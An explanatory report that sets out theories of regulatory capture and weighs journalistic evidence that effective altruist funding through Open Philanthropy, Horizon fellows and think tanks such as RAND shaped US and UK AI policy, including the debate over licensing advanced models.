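# Ideological capture of regulators and the dispute over effective altruist influence on AI policy

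## What is regulatory capture, and can ideas capture a regulator?

Regulatory capture is the theory that government agencies come to serve the industries they regulate instead of the public. Since 2023, when Politico ran several reports on the subject, critics have argued that staff and think tanks funded by donors close to effective altruism have captured AI policy. The funders, the think tanks and others dispute this.

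Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. The most serious of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker at the centre of the dispute, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had directed more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, housing and farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and had funded work on AI safety since 2015. It justifies that work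 by arguing that AI companies invest too little in safety because they reap the rewards of moving fast while other people bear the risks.

### Why industries get the regulation they want

The classic statement of capture theory is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to the industry's advantage. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures for everyone's benefit.

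Governments have the power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Cash is often less attractive than barriers to entry, because new firms enter the industry to share it. His main example was the quotas on oil imports, which he estimated cost Americans at least $5 billion a year.

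Stigler argued that voters put up with this because compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones, a point he took from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). The quotas' $5 billion annual cost, spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, came to about $25 each, too little for anyone to study oil policy, find allies and lobby Congress. The oil companies were few, knew what the quotas were worth to them, and could pay for campaign contributions, party workers and lobbyists. Elections do little to correct the imbalance, since a voter chooses one representative for hundreds of issues at once. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes determined enemies of all ten and wins the gratitude of few consumers.

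Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. He studied American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back their new competitor. States with short average rail hauls, where trucks competed best, had stricter limits, and states with many farm trucks had looser ones. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that long rail hauls may just indicate thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They add that Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the regulated industry has held up poorly. Within a few years of the article, the United States began to deregulate airlines and trucking, and it had also introduced environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Stigler's account of which groups organise and which do not has lasted.

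### What a charge of capture has to prove

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators, often with little evidence except that banks had done well. Carpenter and Moss responded with a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. An accuser has to establish each of the definition's three parts.

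Anyone who alleges capture must say what policy would have served the public interest, clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove them wrong. Carpenter and Moss do not say how to measure the public interest. Some people would use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others a calculation of economic welfare.

For a regulator to count as captured, policy must have shifted toward the interests of the regulated industry. But Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand. They accept that labour unions can also capture a regulator, as can activists who value safety or the environment more highly than the public does.

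*Intent and action.* The industry must have knowingly worked to bring about the shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that the industry benefited or had a motive does not by itself prove capture. An industry can profit from an official's mistake, coincidence or a rule that also serves the public, and nearly every industry has a motive.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Suppose a safety rule, properly written, would bring the public a net benefit of 100. If industry pressure cuts the benefit to 60, capture is weak, and scrapping the rule would make matters worse. If pressure turns the benefit into a loss, capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or with an entirely new rule and agency. The distinction depends on how much the public loses, so even officials who act wholly for an industry are only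 weakly captured if the public still benefits on balance.

Philip Wallach of the Brookings Institution called the definition "exceptionally demanding" in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the book. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest case to meeting it. By Stigler's account, the board had not let in one new major airline since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss concede that proof that the airlines caused the policy "remains elusive".

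### Smiley v. Citibank and the gap in the theory

In the same book, the law professor James Kwak's chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) discusses cases where the first part of the definition is hard to apply. It opens with a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees, which she said broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card subsidiary because of the favourable rules. In the Supreme Court, twenty-five states and several consumer groups backed Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the regulator backed Citibank. The Court deferred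 to the regulator.

A federal agency intervened in a pending case on the side of a company it supervised. This looks like capture, but the agency had a respectable argument. If banks don't have to follow fifty different sets of fee rules, their costs fall and credit may become cheaper for everyone. The officials may have believed this, or they may have reached their view by reading the statute, without thinking about the public interest at all. Kwak finds it similarly difficult to establish capture across two decades of financial deregulation. Regulators repeatedly favoured the banks, but for most of these decisions, nobody can show that a clearly identifiable public interest was on the other side.

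Older theories described officials as either seeking personal gain or doing what seems right to them. Kwak objects that the second description doesn't explain where officials get their idea of what is right. Interest groups are entitled to persuade regulators with evidence and argument, but they can also influence them through pressures unrelated to the merits of their case. Kwak calls this cultural capture and describes three mechanisms behind it.

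**Identity.** People favour those they see as members of their own group, even when the group formed by chance. Kwak cites an experiment with trainee officers whom the Swiss army had assigned to platoons at random. Participants trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, and were more trustworthy toward them. The random assignment rules out the explanation that platoon-mates had more in common to begin with.

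Bank regulators and bankers had much in common. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

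**Status.** People defer to those of higher status and copy their opinions, even on matters where the status is irrelevant. In an experiment by Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel, participants took a trivia quiz, and the researchers then named some of them "stars". Participants thought the quiz decided who became a star, but the choice was effectively random. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Players offered more to stars than to others.

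Before the crisis, the financial industry had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel laureates in economics. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a method that famous economists endorsed. Kwak accepts that deferring to experts is often sensible, but he is concerned that adopting the newest financial theories also made officials feel more important.

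**Relationships.** Officials find it harder to act against people they meet often and whose approval they want. Kwak's evidence includes a trust game that the economist Steven Tadelis ran with randomly shuffled pairs. Players cooperated less when their partners could not see what they had done. The shuffling gave them little chance to profit from a good reputation, so they probably cared what others thought of them.

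Although this pressure could help any side, in practice it helps whichever side can keep sending people to meetings. Consumer groups campaigned hard while Congress was debating financial reform in 2009 and 2010, but once the agencies began writing the detailed rules, the banks had far more staff to send. Gary Gensler, who then led the agency that regulates derivatives, said early in 2011 that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations. This is Stigler's problem of organisation again, except that the influence comes from familiarity instead of campaign money.

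None of these experiments involved regulators. They are good evidence that the tendencies exist, but the claim that those tendencies influence banking rules rests on Kwak's reasoning and on anecdotes such as the bank visit.

### When to expect it, and what to do about it

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most under these conditions:

- regulators and the industry's representatives are very similar people;
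- the industry has a social purpose with which regulators can identify;
- it enjoys high social, cultural or intellectual status;
- the two sides have many social connections;
- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would gain from each policy.

This kind of capture should also grow as bribery and similar practices become harder, because an industry that cannot buy a decision has to win it by other means. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak named technology as a likely setting, since people see the industry as the future and struggle to judge its claims. He added that technology firms often face organised opponents, which the mortgage lenders of the early 2000s did not. He did not consider think tanks much of a safeguard. They can test an industry's claims, but an industry can also fund one that already agrees with it, so that its position appears under a more respectable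 name, a practice he called "idea laundering".

Kwak's remedies mostly aim to expose officials to other people and arguments. Agencies could recruit from a wider range of backgrounds and employ devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view and force colleagues to justify it. An official public advocate could speak for consumers in an agency's proceedings, and outside reviewers, such as academic advisory boards or the White House office that checks new regulations, could examine the evidence behind a decision. Kwak does not expect too much of these remedies. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change course.

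Other scholars have described related forms of influence. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes "information capture", in which a well-staffed group can overwhelm an agency with complex material because the agency has to consider everything outsiders submit. The economist Willem Buiter used "cognitive regulatory capture" to describe how officials absorb the outlook of the businesses they oversee "as if by osmosis". Jon Hanson and David Yosifon's "deep capture" is broader, covering the beliefs of society in general as well as those of officials.

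### How far the idea reaches

Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture is hard to establish. An official always has several possible reasons for holding a belief, and the social pressures he describes mostly encourage beliefs that already have a plausible justification. Researchers can isolate these pressures in a laboratory but hardly in an agency, so in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. The mechanisms are also as old as human society, so they cannot by themselves explain why deregulation came when it did. Elections offer a simpler explanation for part of the deregulation, because presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had favoured it long before they reached Washington. In a blog post about the chapter, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture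 from "plain old ideology".

Another difficulty is that cultural capture may not be intentional. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as every other kind of capture, so it counts only if an industry set out to shape the intellectual climate for its own benefit and at the public's expense. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is "not conspiratorial" and is partly a side effect of ordinary lobbying. Much of what he describes would therefore fail their test, and his chapter acknowledges that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in their strict sense.

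Wallach thinks the concept of capture harms debate because it lets people who call an agency captured avoid showing why its policy is bad, and dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a knowing or unknowing tool of special interests. He singles out Kwak's chapter, which he says treats people who want strict bank rules as reasoning and people who want looser ones as victims of influence. His warning about how people use the term is fair, though Kwak himself says that the deregulators had plausible arguments. People can guard against this misuse by doing what Carpenter and Moss ask, which is to defend a view of the public interest before alleging that someone has departed from it.

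"Ideological capture" is a broader term than Kwak's. He discusses it in a separate essay, *Incentives and Ideology* (2014), which responds to the law professor Adam Levitin, who had listed it among the ways banks influence their regulators. Kwak's example is the belief, shared by Alan Greenspan at the Federal Reserve and Larry Summers and Timothy Geithner at the Treasury, that lightly regulated financial markets are good for the economy. Changing an agency's budget or reporting line changes its staff's incentives but may not change such a belief. In Kwak's essay, the belief still benefits an industry, which pays for research and lobbying to spread it. In its broadest sense, the term means that officials have adopted an outside group's beliefs about the public interest, whether or not the group has any commercial stake.

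The US Environmental Protection Agency has a reputation for independence from the companies it regulates, but some of its opponents have accused it of capture by environmental groups. Kwak attributes the agency's independence to identity, which he also holds responsible for the deference of bank regulators. People who want to protect the environment apply for jobs there, and they see their interests as opposed to industry's. Yet he told ProMarket that this sense of mission is "not really capture". The distinction can be defended on the grounds that nobody had to win over officials who arrived with their convictions, but it is harder to maintain if an outside group helps to choose those officials. The legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, whom Kwak cites, doubt that conviction explains much at the agency. They think its staff care more about their careers, the quality of their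 work and the norms of their professions.

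## What did reporters find about effective altruist money and staff in AI policy?

Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit that he said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Grant records and the organisations' statements confirm the payments. It is less clear what the fellows did, how the programme chose them, and whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

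### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing regime with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who came to Congress directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

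The funders' records support much of this. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 in grants to the 2022 cohort of fellows and some of their hosts. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee and a Defense Department policy office among the hosts. It also lists think tanks with no particular connection to effective altruism, such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

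Fellows work full-time for an office while an outside organisation pays them. Bordelon traced the legal basis to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law on temporary assignments to government. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists a standard stipend of $105,000 a year for placements starting in 2023, or $70,000 for junior fellows at think tanks. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said Horizon's team ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had a legal entity that could pay fellows directly.

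Bordelon wrote that the fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. He inferred this from photographs of two fellows, one from Heinrich's office and one from Rounds's, at a closed Senate forum on AI, and from an Open Philanthropy web page that mentioned "drafting legislation". But that page was for applicants and described what congressional fellows typically do.

The host offices described the fellows' roles as more modest. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said much the same about its fellow. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee, which later hired its fellow full-time, said the fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson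 would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Offices have reason to play down an outsider's part in their work, but Bordelon cited no draft or email that contradicted them.

### How the programme chose its fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's team were consultants.

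Bordelon contrasted these denials with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

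The programme's earlier recruitment material is harder to reconcile with the denials. In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Besides the right level of seniority, it first wanted applicants to have "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", followed by aptitude for policy work and relevant expertise. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority.) The organisers, posting as Technology Policy Fellowship, said they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus, and described this as a difference from older schemes such as TechCongress. On the application form, they asked candidates how their interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals.

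So agreement with the funder's priorities was an explicit criterion for the first cohort, which included the fellows in Heinrich's office and at Senate Commerce. No similar evidence has emerged about the cohorts Horizon later chose under its own name. The dispute also depends partly on what counts as screening for beliefs. A person can be interested in catastrophic risks without thinking a catastrophe is likely, and on that reading the 2022 document is compatible with the denials. The 2021 wording is much harder to reconcile with them because it refers to alignment.

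### The think tanks and Alstott's licensing proposal

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were far larger than its initial spending on the fellowship. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, almost all of the center's funding. It also gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI.

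RAND, a well-known American policy research organisation, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. According to Open Philanthropy, he put the April money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

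All three organisations said donors did not determine their findings. CSET's spokesperson said it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. CNAS's spokesperson said it took no institutional positions on policy. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, cited strict rules against influence by funders.

Bordelon's most specific evidence of an attempt to influence legislation was an email sent on 19 April 2023 by Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND. Bordelon described Alstott as a well-known effective altruist. Alstott sent several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar established, a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He noted that the proposal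 was "not a RAND report" and asked the email's recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet.

Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. The email dates from the same month as the $5.5 million gift, but any causal link between the two is an inference, which RAND rejects. Matheny also publicly recommended licensing, to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

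### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

These funders and the AI companies have several financial ties. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic.

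There were also personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April 2023 gift to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four board members when Bordelon's article appeared. Matheny had joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member oversight body, the month before.

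Nobody disputed these facts, but people disagreed about what they implied. Levine said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". The Anthropic investment was therefore the clearest way for Moskovitz to profit from an AI company's success, and he promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he transferred the stake to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million.

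### The British taskforce

Bordelon also wrote that researchers with ties to effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but he gave no details. In 2023 the British government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce to research AI safety, with an initial £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

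Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) named one of the people involved, the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked at the time. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which the government had enlisted as a partner for its AI summit. Byline Times asked the responsible department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not answer. The article also referred readers to a Politico report on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on the AI plans of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Christiano's connections are good evidence that people from this network had a place in British policy, but one adviser's history is not enough to support the much stronger word "dominate".

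### Fellows with industry money

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 3 December 2023) described a second group of congressional fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI specialists with Heinrich, Rounds, three other senators and the Senate Banking Committee. About 35 percent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. Heinrich's and Rounds's offices already had Horizon fellows.

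The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next class of fellows would arrive too late for the debate on AI legislation. He then asked friends at the companies to contribute, and said he did so on his own initiative. The fellows started in October. AAAS, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said that the companies had no part in choosing fellows or offices.

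Horizon contributed $150,000 to the AAAS scheme. Zwetsloot said the money was "leftover general funds", given because Congress urgently needed AI expertise. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who hosted one of the six, said that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed", especially on technology. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. TechCongress, which had placed nearly 100 fellows since its founding in 2015, also began with money from a technology billionaire, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it no longer took corporate money. Outside money for congressional technology staff was therefore common well before Horizon existed, but Horizon differed in how much of its early support came from one funder with a declared interest in AI risk.

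### RAND's part in Executive Order 14110

In mid-December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements for developers of the largest models. He also cited a RAND spokesperson, who described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

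Matheny had taken some credit for the order before it came out. He said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The extent of RAND's involvement is disputed.

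Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This overlap would be strong evidence of influence if the ideas were RAND's alone, but Cruz did not show that they were. RAND was already advising the White House, so Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew officials were considering.

### The warning to NIST

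Later that month, Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported on a possible further role for RAND. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, was setting up an AI Safety Institute under the executive order. On 2 November, NIST staff told the House Science Committee they planned to give research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice.

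Six members of the committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST on 14 December. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvements that come from expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The letter did not name any prospective recipient, but its footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Politico identified RAND as a prospective recipient through two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company.

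The committee chair's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups, and RAND did not respond. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. The lawmakers' worries about research quality and transparency are on record, but the claim that RAND was to receive a grant comes from the two anonymous sources.

### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent RAND a letter giving it two weeks to explain its role in the executive order. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order, the people RAND had since hired from the federal government, and any staff paid by other organisations since January 2021. Much of the letter concerned a separate accusation that RAND had helped the Biden administration censor social media.

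In the letter, Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He put its 2023 gifts to RAND for AI work at $16 million, which matches the $5.5 million from April plus the $10.5 million it gave in October, the month of the executive order. With the $10 million for biosecurity, the year's total was $26 million.

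Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2024 and later added $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million more in May 2025. These gifts bring the total since April 2023 to at least $37 million in six gifts, all for Matheny to allocate.

### The Buchanan documents

The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents about the earlier appointment of Benjamin Buchanan, who had directed a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET, and reported on them in April 2026. Matheny, a colleague from CSET, had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan in to help with AI policy while Matheny was serving in the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Buchanan went on to play a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

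Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in government, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. He was connected to Open Philanthropy through his previous employer, CSET, which depended on its grants.

The Examiner linked Buchanan's appointment to Anthropic because Moskovitz had invested in the company around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and because Anthropic later supported export controls. The Examiner's example of that support was a 2025 letter to the Trump administration, sent long after the appointment. The investment and the appointment are documented, but the suggestion that one influenced the other is an inference. The Examiner also cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors were dictating anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

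Buchanan said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

### Horizon in 2026

Horizon has grown since Bordelon's first report. More than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements since 2022, and it was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement the Horizon Institute for Public Service posted early that year. Salaries now run from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers. The upper end probably reflects a new senior level, described in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), for people with 12 or more years' experience, who may lead teams and advise senior decision-makers.

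Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, reported in a favourable assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme was still in a policy or public service role. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at the time. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also hosted fellows.

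The Examiner found firmer evidence of policy work than Bordelon had in 2023. According to Horizon, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", and another had researched such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations decide what fellows do. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

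It is unclear how much Horizon still depends on its original backer. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked in 2023 what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. Another 46 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give to a charity without being named in its tax filings, so the original source of that money is unknown.

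## Does this influence count as capture?

Licensing is the policy that fits Stigler's theory most closely. A rule that companies need government permission to develop the most advanced AI models is a barrier to entry, and Stigler thought industries often preferred such barriers to cash subsidies. The easiest way to test the accusation of capture is therefore to ask who would gain from licensing.

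### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a licensing regime would entrench "existing monopolies" because only some companies could cope with it. She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would lock in the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic by promoting licensing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, agreed that limits on who can work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

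Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that licensing would do the opposite. He said rules for the most advanced models would impose costs only on companies with vast resources, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt.

Levine and Raji have different competitors in mind. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year to obtain and keep. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for a company that earns $100 million and wants to build a model of the same class. A start-up that makes small models for hospitals would not need a licence and would pay nothing. Levine is right about the hospital start-up, but OpenAI has more to fear from the company trying to catch up. Licensing would also protect incumbents far more if the regulator could turn newcomers away at its discretion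 than if it had to approve anyone who passed a published test.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement fits poorly with the theory that Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted licensing for financial reasons, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had received only a grant.

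### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is the classic explanation of how sincere campaigners and self-interested companies often come to want the same rule. Yandle, an economist, had joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, but he was more surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

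Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model takes its name from laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer. He thought such campaigns succeeded most often when the public was worried about a problem and the remedy also moved money toward an organised group.

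R Street, a free-market think tank, applied the model to AI in 2026, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It considers many of them "undoubtedly sincere" and accepts that people in the companies may share their concerns. But it argues that the rules they seek would cost small firms proportionally more, and that the leading companies have reason to want protection. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. These figures are evidence of a motive, but Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive as proof of capture. R Street does not identify a rule that an AI company obtained in this way.

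In Yandle's model, a sincere campaign can still enrich incumbents, so defenders of the network cannot answer Raji by pointing out that the fellows are sincere. Critics also cannot infer from a company's gain that the campaigners are acting for it. The model doesn't settle whether a rule is good, since a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it.

The comparison with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists is imperfect. A bootlegger already operates outside the law, so the closing rule doesn't restrict him, whereas OpenAI would need a licence and would gain only if the requirement hurt its rivals more. Another difference favours the critics, because Yandle's Baptists own no shares in the bootlegger's business, while some AI safety advocates have a financial stake in AI companies.

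### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He called the Horizon fellowships a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a seemingly separate foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts.

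Levine called the idea that money motivated the funders or their grantees "misguided". Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he funded nonprofits, to make advanced AI safer. His reported transfer of the stake to his charity makes his pledge to give away any returns more credible, but it only prevents him from profiting personally. While the charity holds the shares, it will have more to spend if Anthropic prospers, and some of that money may go to people who advise governments on AI. Selling the stake to an unconnected buyer would have removed the charity's financial interest too.

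Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, defended outside fellows by arguing that government lacks experts. He said offices needed their own permanent specialists, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them, and he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Politico found that both supporters and critics attributed the network's growth largely to the shortage of experts. Stretton's rule, applied evenly, would also exclude the AAAS fellows, for whom AI companies directly supplied about a third of the funding. Unless Congress then paid for replacements, its members would depend more on lobbyists.

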